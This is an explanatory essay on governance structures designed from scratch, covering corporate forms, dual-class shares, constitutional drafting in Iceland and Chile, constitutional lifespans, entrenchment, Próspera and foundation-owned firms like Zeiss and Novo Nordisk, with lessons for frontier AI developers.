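# Governance structures designed from scratch: what worked, what failed, and what carries over to frontier AI developers

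## What it means to design governance from scratch

A governance structure is the set of rules that determine who makes an organisation's decisions, how those people gain and lose office, and how the rules themselves can change. Most founders copy an existing structure. A new company adopts the usual arrangement of shareholders and directors, and a new democracy adopts some mixture of parliament, president and courts. A few founders have instead produced a clean-slate design, by starting from what they wanted the organisation to achieve and working out the rules from there. The core of such a design is its charter, the founding document that sets out these rules, such as a state's constitution.

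In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked what system a company, nonprofit, informal association or country should set up if it can start from scratch and do it however it wants. He was looking for options radically different from the common ones, rather than another comparison of presidential and parliamentary systems. He thought the stakes were high because founders in effect make this choice once, since any later change has to pass through the rules they chose.

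AI companies gave Karnofsky his most practical reason for asking how to design governance. Over several years he had spoken with the heads of more than three organisations that could not find a structure to suit them. A company that trains AI might end up with a normal commercial product, or it might change the world permanently, and he saw no good case for leaving a decision that large to whoever happened to invest. But a small company whose work few people understand can't realistically give everyone on earth a vote. He mostly saw founders adopt a common structure, make a few changes and hope to sort out the rest later. He thought this was the right course given how little anyone knew, but it made him nervous because a structure gets harder to redesign as more people acquire a stake in it.

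His other reasons were more remote. New states will appear someday, perhaps in space, and their founders will probably copy existing constitutions unless somebody has worked out alternatives. He also hoped for help with the ethical problem of how a person who partly believes several moral theories should act. Some philosophers picture these theories as holding seats in a parliament.

Karnofsky found little to read on any of this. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, covers voting methods but not most of the subject. He knew of no systematic review of the unusual structures that companies had tried, and no theory of when a legislature should have one chamber, two or ten. He mainly wanted qualitative reports of which problems did and did not come up. Legal scholars have since filled a small part of the gap. Fan and Nguyen (2025)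 examined OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and proposed that the law should require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. A *Harvard Law Review* chapter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), raised doubts about whether the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic can ensure safety. This work is useful, but it covers only a handful of young companies and is much narrower than the catalogue Karnofsky had in mind.

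### The standard forms

Nearly every clean-slate design for a company starts from one of four existing forms and alters it.

The ordinary shareholder company is the plainest governance structure. Most large American companies register in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting. The directors form a board that oversees the company and hires and dismisses its chief executive. They owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. Courts will not second-guess a business decision that directors took carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this "business judgment rule" the centrepiece of the state's company law.

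People who live next to the factory, or whose jobs the product replaces, have no vote. Directors must keep the company within the law, so these outsiders have whatever protection existing law gives them, which may be very little when the technology is new.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Some nonprofits have members who vote, but usually the board fills its own vacancies and nobody else can remove its members. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Karnofsky drew on his own service on several boards to describe the typical one: three to ten people, most with other jobs, who meet every few months and know little about the organisation. By majority vote they can dismiss the chief executive, dissolve the nonprofit or remove one another. Having no shareholders removes the pressure to maximise profit, but also the easiest way to raise large sums. It also leaves unclear what the board should pursue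 instead of profit, since mission statements are often vague. Karnofsky traced the oddity of nonprofit boards to the unanswered question of who should fill the role that shareholders or voters normally have. This problem is extreme for an AI company whose decisions affect everybody.

Founder control is a third option. Founders who want to sell shares but keep power create classes of shares with different voting and economic rights. At SpaceX, the public's shares carry one vote each, while shares held by Elon Musk and a few insiders carry ten. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Musk has a claim on about 42% of the company's cash flows and more than 80% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing provides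 for a single founders' share with 50.1% of the vote on almost every matter and no economic rights. Public buyers divide the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders' share on those matters.

Such arrangements used to be rare. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted them in 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025, or 41%, compared with about 10% for the whole period since 1980. Investors who dislike them can do little. Some Meta investors have asked for a gradual return to one vote per share. Their proposal, on the investor network PRI's page *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, put Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes above 61%, so he decides whether any such proposal passes.

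Karnofsky called founder control "essentially a dictatorship". Its defenders reply that a founder with a long view needs protection from impatient investors, and that may well be true. But Adams and Ferreira point out that visionaries can be wrong, and the shares that give them control also protect them when they are. People outside the company depend on the founder's character, because he can overrule investors for their sake but can't be outvoted if he stops caring about them.

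The public benefit corporation comes closest to accounting for outsiders' interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, it is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit stated in the charter. However, under the same statute, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit or to those whom the company's conduct affects. Directors meet the balancing requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, a plaintiff would need a stake of $2 billion.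 The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report.

Goldblatt writes in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that legislators designed the benefit corporation for ordinary businesses that wanted to take on a purpose, and argues that it does not work as intended when an organisation that already has a mission adopts it to make profit legitimate.

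Benefit corporation status is also easy to abandon. Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in March 2023, became a benefit corporation under that state's law in April and ended the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. The public had no vote on the change, although the company's stated purpose was to benefit it. A year later, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

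Most frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have conventional governance structures. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Google DeepMind (as part of Google), DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, but a nonprofit foundation also controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

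### Ideas that few have tried

Karnofsky listed several governance devices that he thought any founder free to design their own structure should consider, but he saw hardly anyone use them where the stakes were high.

Several designs address voters' lack of time to study a question. Under sortition, organisers choose decision-makers by lot. In Karnofsky's extreme version, 1,000 randomly selected Americans would spend several months, perhaps with pay, choosing the president for everybody else. Under liquid democracy, voters hand their votes to someone they trust, as shareholders already do by proxy.

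Other designs protect minorities. In an ordinary legislature, a coalition with 51% of the votes controls all of a $1 trillion budget. Under proportional decision-making, a group with a fifth of the votes would control a fifth of the money. Proportional chances voting extends the idea to decisions that can't be divided. If 70% of members favour a bill, a lottery passes it with 70% probability. Members negotiate before the draw, so the majority has a reason to offer concessions to improve its odds. Quadratic voting lets people cast extra votes on the issues they care about most, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. One vote takes one credit, two take four, and three take nine.

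Some devices also work against incumbents. Soft term limits require a representative to win a larger supermajority (a required share of votes above one half) for each further term. A more drastic device, the periodic reset, puts the ten draft constitutions with the most signatures on a ballot at fixed intervals. The winner replaces the existing constitution but may not abolish the reset.

Finally, a charter could give formal power to people with expertise or a good record of predictions. The extreme case is futarchy, in which prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, directly control decisions. Karnofsky was wary of such designs because people would fight over any official measure of competence.

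### The parts of a structure

Each of these devices replaces only one part of a governance structure. Sortition, for example, changes who votes but not who can sue. It therefore makes sense to examine a structure's parts before judging the whole. The table lists nine parts and, for comparison, how a Delaware shareholder company usually handles each.

| Part | Question | Usual answer in a shareholder company |
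|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Who writes the charter, and whose consent makes it binding? | The founders write it and file it with the state |
| Ownership of votes | Who holds the votes, and can they sell them? | Shareholders, who can sell vote and share together |
| Enforcement | Who can go to court if leaders ignore the rules or the purpose? | Shareholders |
| Appointment | Who chooses the leaders? | Shareholders elect the board; the board picks the chief executive |
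| Dismissal | Who can remove them? | The board removes the chief executive; shareholders can replace directors |
| Review | Who outside management examines decisions, and can they overturn any? | Courts, which rarely interfere with careful and disinterested directors |
| Voting | How do people vote, and how many must take part? | By share, with a majority of shares as the default quorum |
| Mandate | What is the organisation for? | Usually any lawful business, for the shareholders' benefit |
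| Amendment | How do the rules change? | Usually by a board decision and a shareholder vote |

On this view, the standard forms look more alike. A public benefit corporation has a new mandate and slightly different rules on enforcement, but the same people, the shareholders and the board they elect, still control appointment, dismissal and amendment. Special founders' shares change who holds the votes, and therefore who wins every election, but they do not add a purpose.

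### Three tests, and what cases can prove

Companies, online communities and states differ greatly, but the same three questions apply to the governance structures of each: did the structure survive, did anyone use it in a real conflict, and did it change the result?

Survival is the easiest to check. xAI's benefit status lasted about thirteen months. Lasting a long time proves less than ending early, though, because a rule that never constrains anyone is easy to keep.

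*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to halt an AI system "that has never been used or tested is a claim, not a fact". The same is true of a power to dismiss a chief executive or veto a merger. The question about conflict matters because such powers are tested only when somebody powerful wants one thing and the rules call for another.

Even then the outcome may be the same as it would have been without the rules. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and he was back a week later, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. A board can also change the outcome without voting, as when an executive drops a plan because the board would refuse it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly warn against counting stops, and prefer to ask how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary. Outsiders seldom see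 those decisions. A strict reading of the record will therefore miss some structures that work by deterrence, and only evidence from inside, such as minutes or testimony, can correct this.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because boards that collapse in public get years of coverage and boards that quietly turn down bad deals get none. Advocates can skew the sample towards successes. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) begins its defence of founder control with Michael Dell, Warren Buffett and the founders of Google. Those are real successes, but the list doesn't show how many founders with the same powers ruined their companies.

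Larger samples help less than one might hope. In a sample of more than 3,300 listings, Ritter found that technology companies with more than one share class beat similar listed firms by almost 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. Yet Adams and Ferreira, who have surveyed this literature twice, about twenty years apart, still find it inconclusive on what such shares are worth. One difficulty is that a founder who can insist on extra votes may already have the company that investors most want, in which case the votes did not cause the returns. A dozen case histories will not settle whether a structure kept a company to its purpose, because they cover far fewer companies and no market price measures that outcome.

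A different problem is that untested designs look successful. Karnofsky observed that an organisation often goes years without a serious question about its chief executive. During those years, no one can tell whether the board would act or give in if one arose.

Karnofsky suspected that much of governance depends on who is in charge and what habits they share, so a structure can turn into something different from its official description. He still thought formal rules mattered, partly because they affect how informal influence works. Consistent with his suspicion, Adams and Ferreira report that chief executives of companies whose shares carry unequal votes do not seem to stay in office longer than others, although one might expect the shares to keep them there. The most helpful cases for separating the effects of rules from those of people are those in which the rules changed and the people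 stayed, or new people inherited the old rules. Such cases are uncommon, and a single conflict under one set of leaders can show that a rule failed but not that a better one would have held.

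## Drafting, adopting and protecting a new constitution

States have written new charters far more often than companies have, and have mostly argued over them in public. Their records make it easier to see at which step a design made from scratch fails.

The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, an early plan of government, failed because the people who were to live under it had not agreed to it. Eight English noblemen, the colony's Lords Proprietors, adopted the plan, which had 120 articles, in 1669. The philosopher John Locke helped to draft it while working for one of the proprietors, Anthony Ashley Cooper. It put the proprietors at the head of the government and tied political power to land. When they later sent out revised versions, the colonists recognised only the text of July 1669, because six proprietors had sealed it as "the unalterable form and rule of Government forever". The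 proprietors suspended the plan in 1690 and tried another version in 1698, but they never put the plan fully into force.

### Iceland: approval without adoption

After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, protests brought down the government, and the parties that won the next election promised a new constitution. Parliament had been promising to revise the existing one since 1944, when it was adopted. It was largely a copy of Denmark's 1849 constitution, with a president in place of the king. *Constitution on Ice* (Gylfason, 2014) gives a detailed account of what followed. Gylfason is an economist who helped write the new draft, and he is a partisan who calls parliament's treatment of it a putsch.

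Iceland's process began in November 2010, when 950 people drawn at random from the population register, with adjustments for sex and region, met for one day to say what a constitution should contain. Citizens' assemblies usually sit for weeks or months. The participants asked for national ownership of natural resources and equal weight for every vote, among other things. Both demands threatened powerful people, because parliament had given vessel owners valuable fishing quotas for free since 1984, and a rural vote counted on average twice as much as one in the Reykjavík area.

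Later that month voters elected 25 people to write the text. Sitting members of parliament could not stand, the parties showed little interest, and 522 candidates came forward. Turnout was about 37%. In January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election because the ballot papers carried consecutive bar codes, which threatened secrecy, and officials had used cardboard dividers instead of closed booths. Gylfason argues that the court had no legal basis for this, since nobody had claimed that fraud affected the result, and that most of the judges had ties to the party that opposed the reform. But the court had previously annulled local elections for breaches of secrecy.

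Parliament responded by appointing the winners to a Constitutional Council with much the same task. One declined, and the next candidate in line took the seat. The drafters now owed their positions to a parliamentary vote that only 30 of the 63 members had supported, with 21 against.

The council worked from April to July 2011 and decided early on to write a new text instead of amending the old one. It broadcast its full meetings, posted drafts week by week and invited comments online, although its three subcommittees mostly met in private. It adopted many of the public's suggestions, more on rights than on the design of institutions. It also added a rule of its own, similar to Germany's for removing a chancellor, that members of parliament who wanted to oust the prime minister would have to name a successor.

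The drafters disagreed about whether to accommodate parliament. Under the 1944 constitution, two successive parliaments had to approve any change, with an election in between. Some wanted to avoid wording that parliament was likely to reject. Others replied that a text faithful to the forum would win a referendum, and that parliament could not then ignore it. The finished draft followed the forum on almost everything, and the council approved it unanimously.

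The government held a referendum on the draft in October 2012. Opponents in parliament had used a filibuster to stop it from holding the vote alongside that June's presidential election, when turnout would have been higher. Of those who voted, 67% wanted the council's proposals to form the basis of a new constitution, and 83% supported national ownership of natural resources. Turnout was 49%, so about a third of the electorate endorsed the draft. The result was not binding, because the 1944 constitution made no provision for binding referendums, and some opponents dismissed it as an opinion poll.

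By early 2013, 32 of the 63 members of parliament had publicly declared support for the bill. Opponents filibustered again, the majority did not use its power to cut them off, and on the last night of the session the Speaker did not put the bill to a vote. The main opposition parties won the next election, and the new government shelved the bill, as Oxford University's politics blog recounts.

Gylfason blames the Speaker and the self-interest of politicians who stood to lose power. He thinks that members would not have dared to reject the bill in an open vote, and that the next parliament would have been too afraid of protests to block it. This is hard to test. Even if the bill had passed that night, the next parliament, led by opponents of the constitution, would still have had to approve it.

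Observers have drawn opposite lessons from the episode. The Oxford blog concludes that politicians should neither draft nor ratify constitutions, while a commentary listed on ConstitutionNet's *Iceland* page is titled "Iceland shows that a UK constitutional convention should involve politicians". Both sides can agree that the people who stood to lose had the last vote. Iceland's drafters could not have followed the Oxford blog's advice, since the constitution in force required parliament's approval. But a compromise that satisfied the politicians might well have given up the forum's most popular demand. Parliament asked whether users of natural resources could pay "fair" instead of "full" consideration. The council refused, fearing that this would give vessel owners a constitutional right to a discount, and a parliamentary committee later wrote "normal" into the bill.

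In 2013 Iceland's parliament changed the procedure for amending the constitution. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, the aim was to make it easier to adopt parts of the draft. Gylfason (2013) objected in *Putsch* that the 1918 referendum on separation from Denmark would have failed under the new rules. In June 2024 another prime minister was still proposing constitutional changes.

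### Chile: two drafts, two rejections

Chile avoided Iceland's problem by giving voters the final decision. Its constitution dates from 1980, during Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, though later governments have amended it many times. After mass protests in 2019, the parties agreed to ask voters whether they wanted a new one. In October 2020, 78% said yes, and 79% chose a convention made up entirely of directly elected members over one in which members of parliament would hold half the seats. Turnout was 51%.

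Chile's convention had 155 members, with equal representation of men and women and 17 seats reserved for indigenous peoples. Each provision needed a two-thirds majority, or 104 votes, so any 52 members could block it. The main right-wing list won only 37 seats, so the rest of the convention could write the text without it, even though the two-thirds rule should have forced the left and the right to bargain. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the draft, which critics had attacked as too long, too left-wing and too radical.

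For the second attempt, an appointed committee of experts wrote a first draft and an elected council of 51 amended it. The threshold for approving a provision fell to three fifths, or 31 votes, so 21 members could block one. This time the right dominated. The Republican Party won 34% of the vote and 23 seats, enough to block provisions alone, and a more moderate right-wing list won 11. The left-wing alliance won 16 seats and, even with the one indigenous member, was four votes short of being able to block a provision. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected this draft too.

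Two explanations for the first defeat do not account for the second. The simplest is that the text was too far to the left for the country, which fits the right's success in the next election, but the same country then rejected a text written by the right. The other is turnout. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in 2022, when turnout reached 86% and over five million more people took part, so many of those who voted on the draft had not voted on whether to write one. That may account for much of the swing between 2020 and 2022, but voting was compulsory both when Chileans elected the second council and when they rejected its work.

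A third explanation for both defeats is that each time, one side won enough seats to ignore the other, wrote the text it wanted, and then needed the votes of people it had ignored. The supermajority thresholds did not prevent this, because they protect a minority only if it wins enough seats to block proposals. I find no decisive evidence against another explanation, that voters were simply tired of the subject and of whoever was in charge.

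Two rejections are too few to settle the matter, and Chile still lives under the constitution of 1980.

### How long constitutions last

It is unusual that a dictatorship's constitution survived two attempts by elected bodies to replace it, because most constitutions are short-lived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) assembled a census of every independent state from 1789 to 2006 and found 792 constitutions, of which 192 were still in force. They counted a constitution as ended when another replaced it or a government formally suspended it. Changes made through the existing amendment procedure counted as amendments, however large.

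Averaging the ages at which past constitutions ended would understate how long constitutions last, because it leaves out those still in force. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for the same problem with patients. It estimates the hazard, the chance that a constitution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. A constitution still in force counts as having lasted through every year observed so far. In their Weibull model, the hazard at age *t* is proportional to *t* raised to the power *k* − 1, so the risk falls with age if *k* is below 1. Each feature of a constitution or country multiplies the hazard by a ratio, and a ratio of 0.5 halves the risk in every year.

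The mean lifespan of a constitution was 17 years. Half lasted no more than 18 years, about 7% lasted less than two, and only 19% reached 50. The mean was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The summary of a later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton), puts the age that half survive to at 19. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) counts only 14 constitutions, out of more than 900, that reached 100 years.

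Wars, coups and other crises made constitutions more likely to end, but over half survived even major shocks. The researchers attributed part of the difference in survival to design, and in later work they grouped the helpful features under inclusion, flexibility and specificity.

Inclusion means that many people take part in making the constitution. The theory is that citizens and officials must enforce a constitution against a government together, because no outside power will, and that each will take the risk only if they expect others to join in. People who helped make the rules are more likely to know and defend them. The evidence is mixed. Approval by referendum or by an elected convention was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in dictatorships. The researchers had no direct measure of who took part in the drafting, and their indirect measures, such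 as whether the country was moving towards democracy at the time, gave only marginal support.

Flexibility had a much stronger effect. A constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review whether laws complied with them, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

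The researchers expected long, detailed constitutions to be brittle, but these lasted slightly longer than short ones. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that detail is a sign that the parties trusted one another enough to agree, that it makes the rules clearer in a crisis, and that it gives interest groups something to defend. These explanations are plausible, but they were offered to explain a result that contradicted the original theory, so they need to be tested on new data.

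The flexibility effect may also be smaller than it appears. Part of it follows from the definitions. If a country rewrites its whole constitution by amendment, as South Korea has done repeatedly, the constitution counts as having survived. If a country with a rigid procedure has to break the rules to make the same changes, its constitution counts as having ended. The researchers partly answer this objection by comparing constitutions across 92 features. Constitutions before and after a year of amendments correlated at 0.98, while replacements correlated with their predecessors at only 0.53, so most amendments do make smaller changes. But calm countries may also be more willing to adopt easy amendment procedures, in which case the calm would explain some of the survival.

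Another weak point is the measurement of flexibility, which Ginsburg and Melton later called "a deceptively difficult enterprise". They credited the political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch with showing why. Some countries have different amendment rules for different clauses, and it is hard to say whether a referendum is a bigger obstacle than a second vote in parliament. The United States constitution is the oldest of all, even though it is short and very hard to amend.

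A constitution can also survive without succeeding. In the 1990s, several Latin American presidents had their constitutions amended so that they could run again. Those constitutions survived because the amendments loosened the very rule meant to restrain the president. Amendments had better results in Norway. Its 1814 constitution has been amended 316 times, and the changes extended the vote from property holders and officials to all adults and turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy.

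### Supermajorities, sunset clauses and unamendable clauses

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, usually by raising the share of votes needed to change it. Every such threshold creates a blocking minority, the smallest group that can prevent a change by refusing its consent. The figures below are for 100 votes, all of them cast.

| Share required | Votes needed to change the rule | Votes needed to block the change |
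|---|---|---|
| More than half | 51 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Three quarters | 75 | 26 |
| 85% | 85 | 16 |

A founder with 20 of the 100 votes has a veto under the 85% rule, because everyone else together has only 80. If the company then issues 50 new votes to investors, a change needs 128 of the 150 votes and the others have 130, so the founder loses the veto without selling any shares. The same arithmetic applies to the supermajority that Anthropic's shareholders need to override the trust that elects most of its board.

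It also matters whether the threshold applies to votes cast or to all possible votes. Iceland's draft won 67% of the votes cast but only about 33% of the possible votes. When the threshold applies to all possible votes, not voting has the same effect as voting no, so opponents can win by keeping turnout low. The threshold itself also needs protection, because a bare majority that can amend a two-thirds requirement can remove it first and then change anything else.

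A mandatory delay can partly substitute for a high voting threshold. In Norway, an amendment proposed in one parliament needs a two-thirds vote in a later parliament, after a general election. This gives voters a chance to remove a temporary majority before it can change the constitution.

Unlike entrenchment, a sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the voters or their representatives renew it. The rule's defenders, rather than the people who want change, then have to assemble a majority. Drafters can also put an expiry date on the entrenchment itself, as in Bolivia's constitution of 1828, which forbade any amendment until 1838. That protects a new charter in its first years without binding people who had no part in writing it, but opponents know how long they have to wait.

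An unamendable clause is one that no majority can lawfully change. Norway's constitution forbids amendments that contradict its spirit, and Germany's postwar constitution makes certain provisions unamendable. These clauses transfer power to judges, who must decide whether an amendment violates them. They can also serve the people who wrote them. Fiji's 2013 constitution, for example, makes its immunity provisions unamendable.

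None of these devices can stop somebody strong enough to discard the whole constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from another term in 1938, but in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one. Mexico's limit of one presidential term, by contrast, has lasted since 1917. Elkins and colleagues attribute the difference to legitimacy, because Mexico's constitution had broad support while few Brazilians were ready to defend a three-year-old text.

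### Próspera: a guarantee against the state that gave it

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, shows how much protection entrenchment gives when the other party makes the law. Honduras authorized such zones in 2013 and allowed them to write many of their own rules. To attract investors, it also promised that a zone could keep its legal regime for years even if a later government abolished the system. Próspera says its guarantee runs for 50 years.

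In April 2022 a new Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law on the zones. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning. The ruling left the guarantee with no basis in Honduran law, because it had been made under an invalid law.

Próspera had already taken the dispute to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for arbitration between investors and states. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the claim at $10.7 billion, more than a quarter of Honduras's annual output. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but El Mostrador reported in June 2026 that the claim was still moving forward and that Próspera was consolidating its hold on land in Roatán despite the court's rulings. Honduras rejoined ICSID on 16 August, which El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) links to the country's wish to attract foreign investment. The zones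 were still legally void in September, according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026).

The guarantee therefore failed to keep the zone lawful, but it may still make abolition expensive. It can do so only because a tribunal outside Honduras can hear the claim. Critics can fairly object that one government should not be able to bind its successors for half a century by exposing them to ruinous compensation claims. The unanimous vote in Congress also suggests that the guarantee had little support among the people it bound.

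### Writing a company's charter early

Unlike Iceland's council, a company's founders can adopt a charter without anyone else's approval. Investors and staff who arrive later accept the rules by joining, whereas Iceland's members of parliament already held the power that the draft would have taken away. This is a strong reason to settle the main rules before the company needs large sums of money and its investors can block them, as parliament could.

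But bargaining continues after early adoption, because an AI developer may need new capital many times and each new investor can ask for changes to the charter as a condition of investing. The founders' own veto may shrink with every issue of shares, as in the example above. They can reduce this risk by protecting the purpose clause with a separate class of votes that new shares do not dilute. They should also work out in advance what a blocking minority could do at each likely funding stage, including whether it could prevent a change that the company's purpose later requires.

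Staff usually have no vote on the charter, but they have a different kind of power, because a company that trains AI depends on people who can easily find work elsewhere. Chile's two drafts passed under the rules of the assemblies that wrote them, but voters rejected both. Founders who write a charter alone could find in the first crisis that staff don't understand it or want to defend it. Consulting staff on a draft takes little effort, and if the theory of Elkins and colleagues is right, it gives the charter more defenders. The evidence from states supports this only weakly, and nobody has run a comparable study of companies.

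It seems better to make a charter's operating details easy to change and its purpose hard to change, and to write the purpose precisely enough that outsiders can recognise a breach. The figures on flexibility don't justify making the whole charter easy to amend, because a company can keep its charter in force while amending away its purpose. Iceland's experience also suggests a simple procedural safeguard. If a charter requires a vote by a fixed date on any proposal with enough support, a hostile chair cannot block the proposal by leaving it off the agenda.

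No charter can protect a company from the government under whose law it exists. A legislature can change company law, license the company's products or forbid them. A developer working in its own country could not normally turn to an investment tribunal, as Próspera could. This is partly reassuring for AI, since the law is the main protection for people outside the company. But governments may make demands that conflict with the company's purpose, such as secret access to a model or the removal of a safeguard. The charter can specify who must decide whether to comply, challenge the demand in court or give up the contract, so that the choice does not fall to the chief executive alone.

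## Foundations that own companies

Whoever holds enough votes can amend a company's purpose clause, so some founders have given those votes to a foundation, which has no owners. A foundation that holds a controlling stake in a business is called an enterprise foundation or industrial foundation. The form is common in Northern Europe and unusual elsewhere, though the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* lists India's Tata Group as an example alongside Carlsberg and Bosch.

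The founder gives shares to the foundation and can't take them back. The foundation has no shareholders of its own. Its charter states what it must do with its votes and dividends, usually a mix of keeping the company healthy and paying for research or charity. The foundation's board normally fills its own vacancies. If it sold the company, the money would belong to the foundation, so a bidder can't win control by making the directors rich. Some charters forbid a sale altogether. The board may still back a bad strategy. The company keeps an ordinary board and chief executive of its own, and it can sell shares to the public as long as the foundation keeps enough votes.

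### Carl Zeiss: a charter for the workplace

Ernst Abbe, a physicist and partner in the Carl Zeiss optics firm in Jena, built his foundation, the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, in stages. He founded it on 19 May 1889, and the culture ministry of the Grand Duchy of Weimar approved its charter two days later (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024). The first deed had only 17 paragraphs and committed the foundation to promoting science. In 1891, Abbe transferred his own shares and those of Roderich Zeiss, the son of the firm's founder, to the foundation, which made it the owner of Zeiss and part-owner of the glassmaker Schott (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024). The detailed statute came into force only in October 1896, so Abbe had fixed the foundation's purpose and the companies' ownership years before he settled how the companies should run.

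The statute was also the companies' constitution, and every employee received a copy. ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019), from a British opticians' association, describes the social rights in the statute as legally enforceable. Each employee had a minimum wage or salary that the company could never reduce, plus a yearly supplement that depended on profits. In a bad year the company could save on the supplement, but to save more it would have had to dismiss people and give them severance pay. Employees also had six days of paid leave a year, and those who joined before the age of 40 qualified for a disability or retirement pension after five years.

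Some of the rules limited what managers could demand of employees. The *Statute of the Carl Zeiss Stiftung*, in a translation of the 1906 text, capped the working day at nine hours. Because this was only a maximum, the company had been able to cut the day to eight hours in 1900 without an amendment. The statute also let the company restrict where former employees worked only if they had held contracts for life, so anyone the company could dismiss was free to join a competitor.

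Employees had less say in decisions than later accounts suggest. ZEISS's *Ernst Abbe* credits them with "co-determination rights", but the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung describes an independent workers' committee that gave advisory opinions to the executive board. Abbe gave employees rights they could enforce in court, but not control of strategy. His provisions for research were also specific, with 14 articles in a 1900 supplement regulating the foundation's donations to the University of Jena.

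Abbe also included a procedure for changing the statute, in section 117. The *Statut der Carl Zeiss-Stiftung zu Jena* records that a revised text took effect under this procedure a year after his death in January 1905, after the state ministry had approved it.

The statute did not protect the foundation after 1945, when Jena was in the Soviet occupation zone. An older Spanish-language account, reproduced by the camera dealer Pacific Rim Camera, puts the foundation's losses at more than 500 million marks, including all its industrial property in the zone, and describes the foundation in 1948 as a pure ruin. The Jena works became state property, while a second Zeiss grew up in West Germany. The two companies fought in court over the name for years and came together again only after German reunification. The foundation now has legal seats in Jena and in Heidenheim, in the former West Germany.

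In 2003 the foundation rewrote its statute and turned the businesses into two stock corporations, Carl Zeiss AG and SCHOTT AG, which it wholly owns. Until then the businesses were not separate companies, so they could not issue shares.

Two parts of Abbe's design have therefore survived: the purpose of promoting science and the foundation's ownership of the companies. The statute was also the companies' constitution for more than a century, until the reform. Its detailed employment rules mattered less as the law caught up with them, which the foundation estimates took about half a century. This is consistent with the argument for making a purpose hard to change and operating details easy to change, although one foundation can't prove it. The detail may also have made Abbe's rules useful, because a worker can sue over an unpaid pension far more easily than anyone can sue over a failure to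 promote science.

### Novo Nordisk: 28% of the capital, 77% of the votes

Zeiss's foundation owns the whole company, so it doesn't need unequal votes. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, has sold most of its capital to outside investors, but its foundation keeps control through two share classes with unequal votes. The first three rows below come from Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025) and the company's rule on votes per share, and the percentages are calculated from them.

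| | A shares | B shares |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 1,074,872,000 | 3,390,128,000 |
| Votes per share | 100 | 10 |
| Total votes | 107,487,200,000 | 33,901,280,000 |
| Proportion of capital | 24.1% | 75.9% |
| Proportion of votes | 76.0% | 24.0% |

The foundation's holding company, Novo Holdings, owns every A share. A and B shares receive the same dividend and differ mainly in their votes, with each A share carrying ten times as many as a B share. If A shares make up a fraction *a* of the capital and each carries *k* times the votes of a B share, their fraction of the votes is *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*). At Novo Nordisk, *a* is 0.241 and *k* is 10, so the A shares carry 2.41 / 3.17, or 76%, of the votes. Novo Holdings also owns B shares, which bring its total to 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk.

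The same formula gives the smallest stake that keeps control. The A shares have half the votes when *a* = 1 / (*k* + 1), which is about 9.1% of the capital when *k* = 10. Novo Nordisk could issue new B shares equal to 165% of its existing capital before the A shares lost their majority.

The company's articles create the share classes. The company describes the A shares as "in principle transferable", but the foundation owns all of them, and its own articles, which the Danish Foundation Authority has approved, forbid it to sell them or give up the difference in voting rights.

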